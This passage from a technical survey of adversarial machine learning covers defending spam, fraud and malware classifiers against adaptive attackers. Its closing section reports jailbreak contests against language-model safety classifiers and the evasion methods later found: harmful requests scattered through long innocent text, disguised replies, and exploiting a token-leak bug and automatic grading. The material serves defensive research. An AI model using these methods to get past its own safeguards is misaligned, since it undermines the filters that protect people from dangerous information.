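With $z=e^{2t-4}$ this becomes the quadratic $(1-q)z^2+q e^2 z=1$, and its positive root gives $t=2+\tfrac12\ln z$.

| Share that adapts | Best threshold | Risk at best threshold | Risk at 2 | Risk at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 | 0.0800 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0452 | 0.0466 | 0.0879 |
| 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.0735 | 0.0824 | 0.0997 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.1097 | 0.1421 | 0.1193 |
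| 0.75 | 1.14 | 0.1369 | 0.2017 | 0.1390 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1587 | 0.2614 | 0.1587 |

When half the malicious inputs come from adapting senders, the best threshold is two thirds of the way from the clean-optimal value of 2 to the attack-optimal value of 1. Suppose the defender can choose only between those two values, and let $q$ be the share of malicious inputs that come from adapting senders. The error rate is then $0.0228+0.2386q$ at threshold 2 and $0.0800+0.0787q$ at threshold 1, so the lower threshold is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.36.

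A defender who doesn't know $q$ needs only its expected value to choose a threshold, because the risk at any fixed threshold is linear in $q$. A defender who thinks $q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should therefore use the threshold for 0.5, which is 1.33. This threshold is also a reasonable hedge. Its risk is 0.048 if nobody adapts, compared with 0.080 for a threshold of 1, and 0.172 if everybody adapts, compared with 0.261 for a threshold of 2.

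The same shortcut fails for the attack budget, so a defender who is unsure about budgets has to average the risk over them rather than plan for the average budget. Suppose half the malicious senders have a budget of 0 and half have a budget of 4. The average budget of 2 suggests a threshold of 1, but the best threshold is 2. Senders with a budget of 4 can make their inputs look exactly like benign ones, which are twice as common. Lowering the threshold therefore adds two false positives for every miss it prevents among these senders. The prevented misses offset half of the added false positives, and the defender has to weigh the other half against misses among the senders who don't adapt. Those senders' inputs are also half as common as benign ones, so the two kinds of error balance at a threshold of 2, as they do without an attack.

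### Putting probabilities on the attacker

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides know each other's costs and gains. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) consider this doubtful in security, where attackers try to conceal such information. Games with incomplete information relax the assumption by giving each player a private type. But the usual solution still requires both sides to agree on how likely each type is, which Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues also find unrealistic.

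Adversarial risk analysis takes the defender's side only. The defender describes what they believe about the attacker's gains, costs and expectations as probability distributions, simulates the attacks that would follow, and chooses the classifier with the lowest expected loss. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) apply the method to spam in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. Their filter flags an observed message $x'$ if

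$$\frac{\sum_x P(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{malicious})}{p(x'\mid\text{benign})}\;\ge\;\eta,$$

where $P(x\to x')$ is the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with $x$ will send $x'$. Dalvi and colleagues use the same sum, except that each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1.

In the running spam example, a message arrives with plain wording and a new domain. The spammer could have reworded the message but could not have changed its domain.

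1. List the possible originals. Of 2,000 spam messages, 140 have this form to begin with, and another 1,260 would have it after rewording.
2. Describe the spammer. Suppose a message that gets through earns 1 and a flagged one earns nothing. Rewording costs somewhere between 0 and 0.8. The spammer expects the filter to flag suspicious wording with probability 0.9, and to flag a reworded message with a probability $r$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The defender treats all values within each range as equally likely.
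3. Simulate the spammer's choice. Draw a cost and a value of $r$. Rewording pays if the cost is below $0.9-r$. Over many draws, it pays 75% of the time.
4. Average over the originals. The defender expects $140+0.75\times1260=1085$ spam messages of this form. There are 392 benign ones, and flagging them has a loss of $3\times392=1176$. Since 1,085 is less than 1,176, the filter passes the message.

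A defender who replaced each range with its average would reach the opposite decision. The average spammer gives up 0.4 to raise the chance of getting through by 0.6, so this spammer always rewords. The defender would therefore expect 1,400 spam messages of this form and have the filter flag them. Flagging is worthwhile only if the chance of rewording exceeds 82%.

Repeating the calculation for the other three kinds of message gives a filter that flags only messages with both suspicious wording and a new domain. Its expected loss is 0.171 per message, compared with 0.180 for flagging every message with a new domain and 0.203 for flagging every message with suspicious wording. These figures hold only until spammers learn what the new filter does and change their expectations.

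The spammer's expectations about the filter are the hardest part to model because they depend on what the spammer thinks the defender believes about spammers, which leads to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues end the chain where the defender has no more information and use a vague distribution there. In their experiment, they simplify this by estimating how suspicious the defender would find each version of a message and letting the spammer's expectation vary around that estimate.

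### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each one contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. A simulated spammer could add one word to each message. The table gives the results when both kinds of error count equally and the defender is only slightly unsure of the spammer's expectations.

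| Filter | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 0.886 | 0.068 | 0.190 |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 0.761 | 0.068 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial risk analysis, attacked | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

(For naive Bayes, the papers print a false positive rate of 0.680, but only 0.068 fits the accuracies.)

The new filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did with no attack. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives, and it depends on spammers continuing to alter their messages, as did the similar improvement that Dalvi and colleagues found. Naveiro and colleagues tested both filters on the same altered messages, so the results don't show how the new filter would do against spammers who had studied its decisions.

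The experiment compared the filter that allows for uncertainty with one that assumes it knows the spammer's expectations exactly, which stood in for the similar method of Dalvi and colleagues. When the simulated spammer behaved almost as assumed, the two filters did about equally well, and a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. When the spammer's expectations differed widely from the assumed ones, the filter that allowed for uncertainty was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 0.87 in every test. But the defender's distributions for the spammer's gains and costs were narrow and centred on the true values, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the filter works when the defender is badly wrong about them.

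The method can also be slow, because each classification requires a simulation for every possible original. If spammers can change any of $n$ words, there are $2^n$ originals. Simulating a random half of them typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy only from 0.919 to 0.905, but simulating a tenth lowered accuracy to 0.841.

### Why a defender might choose at random

The filters so far always give the same answer for the same message, so an attacker who has worked out the rule knows which disguise will succeed. Suppose a defender has two equally good filters, and a spammer can alter a message to get past either one but not both. The spammer will eventually beat whichever filter the defender installs. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the filter for each message, the defender catches half the altered spam, even if the spammer knows both filters and the coin toss. The false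 positive rate is the average of the two filters' rates.

Choosing between the filters at random helps here because no single disguise beats both. It doesn't help in the Gaussian example when every attacker has a budget of 2, because lowering the score as far as possible is the best disguise against every threshold. Knowing which threshold they face therefore wouldn't help attackers.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study attackers who learn a classifier from its past decisions. They prove that if a defender can learn a good classifier efficiently from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can learn a nearly perfect copy. Choosing between classifiers at random limits how accurate the copy can be. If the defender uses one classifier with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and the two disagree on a share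 $\Delta$ of inputs, the attacker's best copy is wrong with probability $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$.

Now suppose the attacker crafts an input that always gets past one of the classifiers and gets past the other with probability $1-\Delta$. The attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)\Delta$ if it targets the first classifier and $1-p\Delta$ if it targets the second. The attacker picks the target with the higher probability, so the defender does best with $p=\tfrac12$, whatever the two error rates are. The attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$.

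Choosing between classifiers at random helps only a little if they are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same limit on the Enron emails, where they trained two filters on separate halves of the features and picked one at random. With small training sets, the attacker's copy was noticeably worse than a copy of a single filter. With more training data, the two filters became more alike and the advantage faded. An attacker who can find an input that beats both filters always succeeds.

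Vorobeychik and Li find that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks should usually run the more accurate classifier. Such an attack spoils some share of the decisions whichever classifier is running, and the more accurate one makes fewer mistakes on the rest.

Choosing between two fixed classifiers is a narrow form of randomisation. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the Nash model of Brückner and colleagues and lets the defender draw a classifier's weights from a distribution. An attacker who doesn't know the exact boundary has to make more changes to be equally sure of evading detection. On spam and PDF malware, the randomised classifiers balanced detection and false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers, including against attacks the designers had not planned for.

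### The equilibrium of random thresholds

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* works out how a defender should randomise when stronger attacks earn more. Attackers choose an action with reward $r$. If detected, they keep the reward but lose $c_d$ in future opportunities. The defender gains $c_d$ from each detection and loses $c_{fa}$ from each false alarm. A fixed threshold is usually unstable because attackers would choose the most rewarding action just below it, and the defender would then want to lower it.

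To find the stable solution, list the possible rewards in increasing order as $r_1, r_2,\dots$ and let $\beta_i$ be the probability that the defender puts the threshold at $r_i$. Moving from $r_{i-1}$ up to $r_i$ earns an attacker $r_i-r_{i-1}$ more and raises the chance of detection by $\beta_i$. Attackers are willing to use both actions only if the gain equals the expected loss, so

$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

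The defender must also be indifferent between neighbouring thresholds. Let $\pi$ be the share of attackers, $\alpha_i$ the probability that an attacker chooses $r_i$, and $P_N(r_i)$ the probability that a normal user does. Flagging $r_i$ as well gains $\pi\alpha_i c_d$ from detections and loses $(1-\pi)P_N(r_i)\,c_{fa}$ from false alarms. Setting the two equal gives

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

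So attackers imitate only the most rewarding part of normal users' behaviour. These formulas hold inside the range of actions attackers use, but need adjusting at the ends of that range.

In the paper's example, a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if caught, and the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. A fifth of users are attackers, and normal users make 20 accesses on average. Under the formulas, attackers make 23 or more accesses, and the defender chooses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability $1/120$. An attacker who makes 100 accesses is caught 64% of the time and earns $100-0.64\times120\approx23$ on average, the same as an attacker who makes 23 and is never caught.

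In the remaining 36% of cases, the defender flags nobody. A 64% chance of detection already removes any advantage from making 100 accesses. If the defender flagged users with 100 accesses more often, attackers would stop making that many, and the extra flags would affect only normal users.

The equilibrium rule also gives the defender the best guaranteed payoff in this game. No attacker can push the payoff below that guarantee, whether they follow a clumsy script or know the exact probabilities.

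### A version for many features and unknown attackers

The model doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them, because a blocked spammer earns nothing. It also assumes that the defender knows the attackers' rewards. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes both restrictions. Attackers come in several types, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. An attacker of type $i$ who sends input $v$ gains $U_i(v)$ if it gets through and loses $L_i(v)$ if it doesn't.

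The number of possible classifiers is astronomical, but the defender can choose one number for each type instead: $G_i$, the most that an attacker of that type may earn on average. If the classifier flags $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, the attacker expects $U_i(v)-\pi(v)\,[U_i(v)+L_i(v)]$. Keeping this at or below $G_i$ for every type requires a flagging probability of at least

$$\pi_G(v)=\max\left\{0,\;\max_i\frac{U_i(v)-G_i}{U_i(v)+L_i(v)}\right\}.$$

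Anything higher would only add false alarms. The defender then picks the values of $G_i$ that minimise the total loss from attacks and false alarms. There is one unknown per attacker type, however many features there are. The defender can estimate the total loss from a labelled sample and minimise it with a linear program, without modelling how normal users behave. The probability that the resulting rule is not exactly optimal falls exponentially as the sample grows.

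Card fraud gives a simple example. Roussillon and Loiseau took 284,807 European card payments from 2013 and replaced the 0.172% that were fraudulent with a simulated fraudster. The fraudster gains the amount $A$ if the payment goes through and nothing otherwise, so the bank flags a payment with probability $1-G/A$ when $A$ exceeds $G$. Suppose a false alarm costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the payment. With a fraud share of $\pi_a$, the expected loss per payment is

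$$\pi_a G+(1-\pi_a)\,\ell\;\mathbb E\big[\max(A-G,0)\big],$$

where the average is over valid payments. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P(A>G)=\frac{\pi_a}{(1-\pi_a)\,\ell}.$$

For $\ell=0.006$, the bank should set $G$ at the amount that 29% of valid payments exceed. For $\ell=0.074$, only 2.3% should exceed it. The trained rules flagged a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 for $\ell=0.006$ and 0.1 for $\ell=0.074$, which limits fraudsters to about €70 and €630 per attempt on average. A fixed cutoff at $G$ would impose the same limit, but it would block every valid payment above $G$ instead of only some of them.

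The same method can handle attackers who don't adapt. Roussillon and Loiseau treat these attackers' behaviour as fixed and subtract the benefit of catching them from the loss due to false alarms. This works as long as the benefit never exceeds that loss.

### Inconsistent decisions and repeated attempts

Random rules can treat identical inputs differently. A bank with $G=70$ could approve one customer's €140 payment and block another's in the same shop, with no reason to give the blocked customer except chance. The models include the average harm of false alarms but not any extra harm from arbitrary treatment, so the rules they produce may be too random where people have a right to an explanation. A bank could reduce this problem by using the random draw to choose which payments to check by phone rather than which to refuse.

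An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter makes a fresh random draw for each message and flags it with probability 0.9, a spammer who sends ten identical copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The €70 limit in the fraud example also applies per attempt, so a fraudster who loses nothing when the bank blocks a payment can try again.

One remedy is to compute the draw from a secret key and the sender's account, so that repeating a message from the same account gives the same result. But the attacker can open more accounts, or make small changes to the message to find an account's threshold. The defender would have to change the key from time to time.

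The other remedy is to penalize failed attempts. If the filter stops each attempt with probability $\pi$, the attacker should expect $\pi/(1-\pi)$ failures before the first success, or nine when $\pi=0.9$. If the attacker loses an account or a stolen card with each failure, repeated attempts are then worthwhile only when one success is worth more than nine accounts or cards. Random rules are therefore most useful where the defender can block an attacker after detection, and least useful where new identities are free.

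### What attackers know

Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the defender's choice before they act, those who see none of it, and those who see part of it, such as the training data but not the finished classifier. A defender who doesn't know which kind they face can treat the attacker's knowledge as another unknown and assign probabilities to it.

In the Gaussian example, the share $q$ in the earlier equation can also stand for the share of attackers who know the current threshold. Suppose all attackers adapt, but the defender secretly lowers the threshold from 2 to $t$ and some attackers still aim for 2. These attackers lower scores between 2 and 4 to exactly 2, which the new threshold catches. Their inputs get through only if they started at $t$ or below, just as if the attackers had not adapted. If no attackers know about the change, a threshold just under 2 has a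 risk of about 0.023 instead of 0.261. If half find out, the best threshold is 1.33 and the risk is 0.110.

Secrecy helps here only because the attackers make the smallest change they think will work. If extra disguise has no downside for them, they can lower every score by the full 2 without knowing the threshold.

A secret feature can lose its value in a similar way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* simulates a defender who first tracks how often users access a valuable server, and later also tracks how many of their connections fail. Attackers who scan a network efficiently cause many failures. The defender gained most from the second feature while attackers didn't know about it. Once they knew, the defender was still better off than with one feature, but most of the gain disappeared. A defender who pays for a new data source should judge it by that smaller gain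 unless the secret is likely to last.

Attackers can benefit from learning only whether a model has a defence. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks with 181 image classifiers, some with defences against altered images and some without. The attacker can't query the target, so they craft altered images that fool a model of their own and hope the images also fool the target. Attacks usually worked better when both models had defences or neither did. The table shows the target's error rate for one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

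| Attacker's own model | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender must reveal which target is in use, the defended target is the best choice. The attacker then matches the attack to it, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can use the undefended target with probability $y$. The attacker's two options then give error rates of $30.01+28.15y$ and $36.41-1.57y$. The defender does best at $y=0.215$, where both rates are 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

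Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for every attack on two image collections. Revealing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. The effect is small partly because attackers can often guess the choice. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the defended target is always the better choice, so the attacker learns nothing from the announcement. An attacker who wrongly assumed an undefended target would cause an error rate of 15.68%, compared with 29.47% for one who guessed correctly.

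The comparison also assumes that a transparent defender can't randomise, but the defender could publish the probability of using each model and keep only the individual choices secret. On ImageNet, attackers who knew the defender used the undefended model 21.5% of the time would still do no better than 36.07%.

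## Measuring risk under attack in deployed detectors

Most of the figures so far for risk under attack come from distributions we made up or from simulated attackers whose abilities the researchers chose. The owner of a deployed detector has to estimate the same risk without knowing the distribution or the attacker.

### What cross-validation measures

Cross-validation estimates only clean risk, since the collected data contain no attacks designed for the classifier under test. If $f_{-k}$ is the classifier trained without part $k$ of the data, and the data are independent draws from one distribution, the average result has the expected value

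$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CV}] = \mathbb E\big[R(f_{-k})\big],$$

where $R$ is the clean risk. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the collected data with replacement, has the same limit.

In the Gaussian example, cross-validation therefore ranks a threshold of 2 above a threshold of 1, even if the attackers' budget is large enough to make 1 the better choice.

### Building a test set that contains the attack

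Biggio and colleagues keep the usual split into training and test data but add a simulated attack. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the attacker. The goal may be to get malicious inputs through, to get legitimate ones blocked or to extract private information. The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights and the classifier's answers to test inputs. Capability covers which data the attacker can touch, how many inputs of each class, and which features can change and by how much.
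2. Work out the attack that best serves the goal within those limits.
3. Build the attacked test set. For each test input, draw a class, then draw whether the attacker has altered it, then pick an example of that kind. Unaltered examples come from the held-out data, and altered ones come from applying the attack to held-out malicious examples.
4. Measure performance, then repeat with stronger attacks.

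A security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength. At zero strength, the curve shows the ordinary test result. The table gives two such curves for the Gaussian example.

| Attack budget | Risk at threshold 2 | Risk at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0228 | 0.0800 |
| 1 | 0.0907 | 0.0907 |
| 2 | 0.2614 | 0.1587 |
| 3 | 0.4320 | 0.3293 |

The curves cross at a budget of 1, so a defender choosing between these two thresholds only needs to know whether the budget is likely to be above 1.

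The curve covers only attacks the defender has thought of. Biggio and colleagues still prefer it to waiting for real attacks, because a defender can fix a weakness found this way before anyone exploits it.

### Logins, network traffic and spam

One case study by Biggio and colleagues is a login system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Many designers believed that such a system was safer than a single check because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this on a public set of matching scores for 517 people. The scores measure how closely each person's face and fingerprint match that person's own records and those of the other 516.

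The system combines the two scores into a likelihood ratio. Impostors are the malicious class here, so accepting one counts as a miss. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepts 0.1% of impostors. It accepts about 10% of impostors who have a perfect copy of the victim's face and about 70% of those who have a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Genuine users are unaffected, so the whole increase counts toward the attack gap.

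Faking the fingerprint probably does more damage because it separates people better, so the system relies on it more. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

In another case study, Biggio and colleagues compared two versions of a network monitor, which is trained on 20,000 packets of normal traffic and raises an alarm when a packet looks different. One version fitted the training packets much more closely than the other. It was slightly better without an attack but worse under attack.

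In this case, the attacker poisoned the training data by planting packets that resembled later intrusions. Once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, the close-fitting version did worse than the smoother one, which hardly changed until the share passed 30%. The close-fitting version treats the area around every training packet as normal, so planted packets cause it to accept similar intrusions.

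A curve can also reveal differences between filters that perform about the same on an ordinary test. In the spam study, Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters, using two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight did about equally well on unaltered mail, but when spammers could add or disguise words, logistic regression with 20,000 words performed clearly better than the rest. Even so, spammers could get all their spam past any of the filters by changing between 30 and 50 words per message.

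### Testing forward in time

Many security researchers train on older data and test on newer data instead of using simulation. *TESSERACT* (2018) argued for this approach in Android malware research and identified two common biases in experiments. Temporal bias arises when a classifier trains on samples newer than some of the test samples, and spatial bias arises when the test set contains an unrealistic share of malware. Correcting these biases reveals weaknesses that a random split hides. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

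In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree model on Windows programs that had appeared by September 2019, then tested it on programs from each of the following twelve months. The programs came from BODMAS, a public collection that records when each one first appeared and which family each malware sample belongs to. The model used static features, such as file size and byte counts, which a scanner can measure without running the program. Its F-measure fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year.

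The table shows the share of malware that the model missed in an early month and in the last.

| Test month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Share from new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 3.2% | 46.7% | 3.5% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% |

With the columns combined, the overall miss rate rose from 4.7% in November to 17.1% in September. New families account for about a fifth of this rise. The rest comes from families that were in the training data but whose newer versions the model missed.

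Attackers may have made those newer versions to evade scanners. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware authors upload early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them. But ordinary software updates also change file sizes and byte counts, so we can't tell evasion from drift by the dates alone.

Saul and colleagues also built a detector that classifies programs by what they do when they run. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the detection rules from reports of malware running in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and classified cases that the rules left uncertain. In September 2020, this detector missed only 3.4% of malware from known families, so most of those programs still behaved in recognizable ways even though their files looked different. We would expect this from disguise, but also from routine updates.

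Trident, the full system, takes a majority vote among the decision tree, the rules and the language model. Its F-measure was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the test year, so it handled that year's changes well. But malware from 2019 and 2020 can't have been written to evade a detector built in 2026.

To state the limit precisely, let $A_{\text{old}}$ be the transformation that attackers used against earlier detectors and $A_f$ their answer to a new detector $f$. Apart from ordinary drift, a test forward in time, such as Brückner and Scheffer's on email, estimates $R_{A_{\text{old}}}(f)$. It leaves out

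$$R_{A_f}(f) - R_{A_{\text{old}}}(f).$$

This difference can be very large. In the Gaussian example, it was 0.477 for the first rule that the defender refitted to an attack.

The malware that Trident's rules missed suggests how attackers might respond to it. Most of it had very short behaviour reports, either because the program had detected the sandbox and stayed inactive or because it had crashed. If more malware authors learned to avoid sandboxes, Trident would have to rely more on static features.

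The language model, Gemini, was trained on data up to January 2025, which may have included information about the malware in the test. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 test samples, compared with 94.2% in the original experiment, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the result.

### Attacking a detector that keeps up with drift

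In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (April 2026) tested whether monthly updates make a detector harder to evade. They used AdvDA, a detector designed for drift, which learns features that look alike in older and newer programs and so needs few new labels. Each month, they trained it on a fixed set of programs that included malware from March to May 2024, plus 500 labelled programs from the current month, and then tested it on the next month's malware. They did this five times, with the last test on malware from December 2024.

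The researchers used two kinds of attack. In the direct attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector and slightly changes its numerical inputs. In the rewriting attack, the attacker sees only the detector's score and rearranges a program's code without changing what the program does. They also trained versions of AdvDA on examples of each attack.

The table shows how often each attack made previously detected malware evade the detector, and the share of malware the detector caught without an attack.

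| Extra training | Strong direct attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Caught with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weak direct attacks | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strong direct attacks | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Rewritten recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Keeping up with drift did not protect the ordinary version from the direct attack, which always succeeded. Training on one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. The version trained on weak direct attacks was also vulnerable to stronger ones. It let through 3.2% of malware under the weak attacks, but 75.9% when the changes could be four times as large.

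The success rate of an attack can be a misleading measure of security because it leaves out malware that the detector misses anyway. If a detector normally catches a share $d$ of malware and an attack frees a share $a$ of what it catches, the total miss rate is

$$1-d(1-a).$$

Under the rewriting attack, the miss rate is about 39% for the ordinary version, 34% for the one trained on rewritten recent malware, and 70% for the one trained on both recent and older malware. The last version has the lowest attack success rate in the table and the smallest attack gap, since the attack raises its miss rate by only one percentage point. But it misses by far the most malware. Defenders should therefore compare detectors by their risk under attack rather than by their attack gap.

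These totals are rough because the researchers measured attack success only on malware that all nine versions had caught. Such malware is probably harder to disguise than the rest, so the true miss rates may be higher.

Neither attack fully represents real attackers. The direct attack changes the detector's input numbers, possibly to values that no working program would produce. The rewriting attack does produce working programs, but its low success rate partly reflects AdvDA's design. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes.

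### Can a drift alarm catch the attack?

Many organizations monitor their detectors for drift. An alarm goes off when new inputs, or the detector's scores for them, differ too much from earlier ones. Since evasion changes malicious inputs, such an alarm might also reveal an attack.

In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (April 2026), Acharya and Zhang asked whether attackers could evade a classifier without setting off an alarm. They trained a neural network on BODMAS and simulated an attacker with complete knowledge of the network. The attacker could change each of 2,381 features by a limited amount, and in some versions also tried to keep the altered malware similar to the original.

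They measured drift with several statistics, including the population stability index, which compares how often scores fall into each of several ranges. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates a negligible shift and one above 0.25 a major shift. The table gives some of their results, with limits in standard deviations of each feature.

| What the attacker tries to preserve | Limit on changes | Malware that passes | Stability index |
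|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.328 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Each file's overall profile | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Each file's distance from the original | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| Similarity of the whole batch | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| Similarity of the whole batch | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |

The only attack in the table with a negligible index got 3.1% of malware through. The classifier was a little over 95% accurate on unaltered programs, so it may have missed most of that 3.1% even without the attack. Attacks that got more than half the malware through all produced a major shift. One attack that stopped early got about 20% through with an index of 0.20, below the usual level for a serious alarm.

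These results look fairly good for the defender, but the comparison makes drift easier to see than it would be in practice. Acharya and Zhang compared altered malware with unaltered malware, whereas a real monitor sees mostly benign programs and doesn't know which ones are malicious. If altered malware makes up a share $q$ of all inputs and nothing else changes, the distribution function of the scores changes by

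$$F_{\text{after}}(s)-F_{\text{before}}(s)=q\,\big[F_{\text{altered}}(s)-F_{\text{original}}(s)\big].$$

With $q=0.01$, even an attack that completely changes the scores of malicious inputs moves the overall score distribution by at most 0.01 at any point. A difference that small is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for a difference between two samples, only if each sample has at least about 37,000 inputs, and ordinary drift would easily hide it.

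A monitor can instead look for unusual individual programs and send them to an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied this arrangement in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). In most of their experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual programs in a month of data, which was 8% of the programs for BODMAS and 12% for a collection of Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the malware passed the classifier and stayed out of those 500.

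The attackers knew a tenth of the training data and used their own model to plan their changes. Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. On BODMAS, their success rate rose from 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest, even though they could alter only 17 of the features without breaking the programs.

Adding a drift detector called CADE changed this pattern. CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of each class, and the largest changes produced programs unlike anything in the training data. The classifier passed them as benign, but CADE was more likely to send them to an analyst. Beyond some point, larger changes therefore made the attack less successful against the classifier and CADE together.

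Another drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program is from the boundary between the classes. A program pushed far into the benign side looks typical by that measure, even if no real benign program resembles it. Transcendent therefore misses some large changes that CADE would detect.

A drift alarm can thus limit how far attackers can safely alter their malware, but how well it does so depends on how it measures drift. Multiplying attackers' success rates against the classifier and the alarm won't give their rate of evading both, because the same change can help against one and hurt against the other. The defender has to test the two together, against attackers who know about both.

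Standard drift detectors can't identify the cause of drift, as Gower-Winter and colleagues noted. If the defender automatically retrains on whatever the detector flags, attackers can plant unusual programs to get them into the training data. Yang and colleagues simulated this with correctly labeled harmless programs that carried a hidden pattern. On BODMAS, 100 planted programs were enough to make the retrained classifier classify at least 87% of malware with the same pattern as harmless.

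Planting more programs sometimes made the combined attack less successful. The drift detectors compress each program into a short code and try to reconstruct the program from it. When they had to distinguish many similar planted programs, they moved some of them away from the centre of the benign class, which made those programs look unusual again. Defenders can't rely on this effect because attackers could plant fewer programs.

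### Filters for language models

Companies that offer language models also use classifiers to block harmful requests. The malicious class consists of requests for dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and attackers reword these requests to get past the safeguards. Such an attack is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most questions on a topic, so it is especially useful to someone who needs help with every step of a complicated process.

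Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two reports on its filters. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes one classifier trained to read requests and another trained to read replies as the model writes them. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from written rules about what is and isn't allowed.

In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but no submission answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Because participants were attacking the filter itself, the test measured risk under attack, which held-out data can't measure.

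But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would stop every jailbreak, so resistance to attack means little without the rate of false refusals. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical filter for questions about chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The protected model blocked more than 95% of a set of artificially generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

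The 95% figure comes from a fixed set of attempts, not from people trying to beat the new filter. Sharma and colleagues also tested a version of the improved filter on prompts from the contest, and it let fewer through than the prototype had. They caution that this result may not be representative, because the participants had not targeted that version. In 2025, researchers found that defences that looked strong on fixed test sets failed against attackers who adapted to them.

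The contest also revealed problems outside the classifiers. A software error, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed, let participants see up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the filter had decided to stop a reply. Many of the best-scoring submissions succeeded by exploiting the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that covered many topics but gave less practical help than their scores suggested. Without a check on the grading, the results would have overstated how well some of the attacks worked.

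### What changed after more testing

The second report, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes two weaknesses that further testing had found in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text, so that the first classifier didn't recognize it. They could also get the model to reply in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

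Both disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss is part of the attack budget. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that others might find disguises that preserve even more of the model's usefulness.

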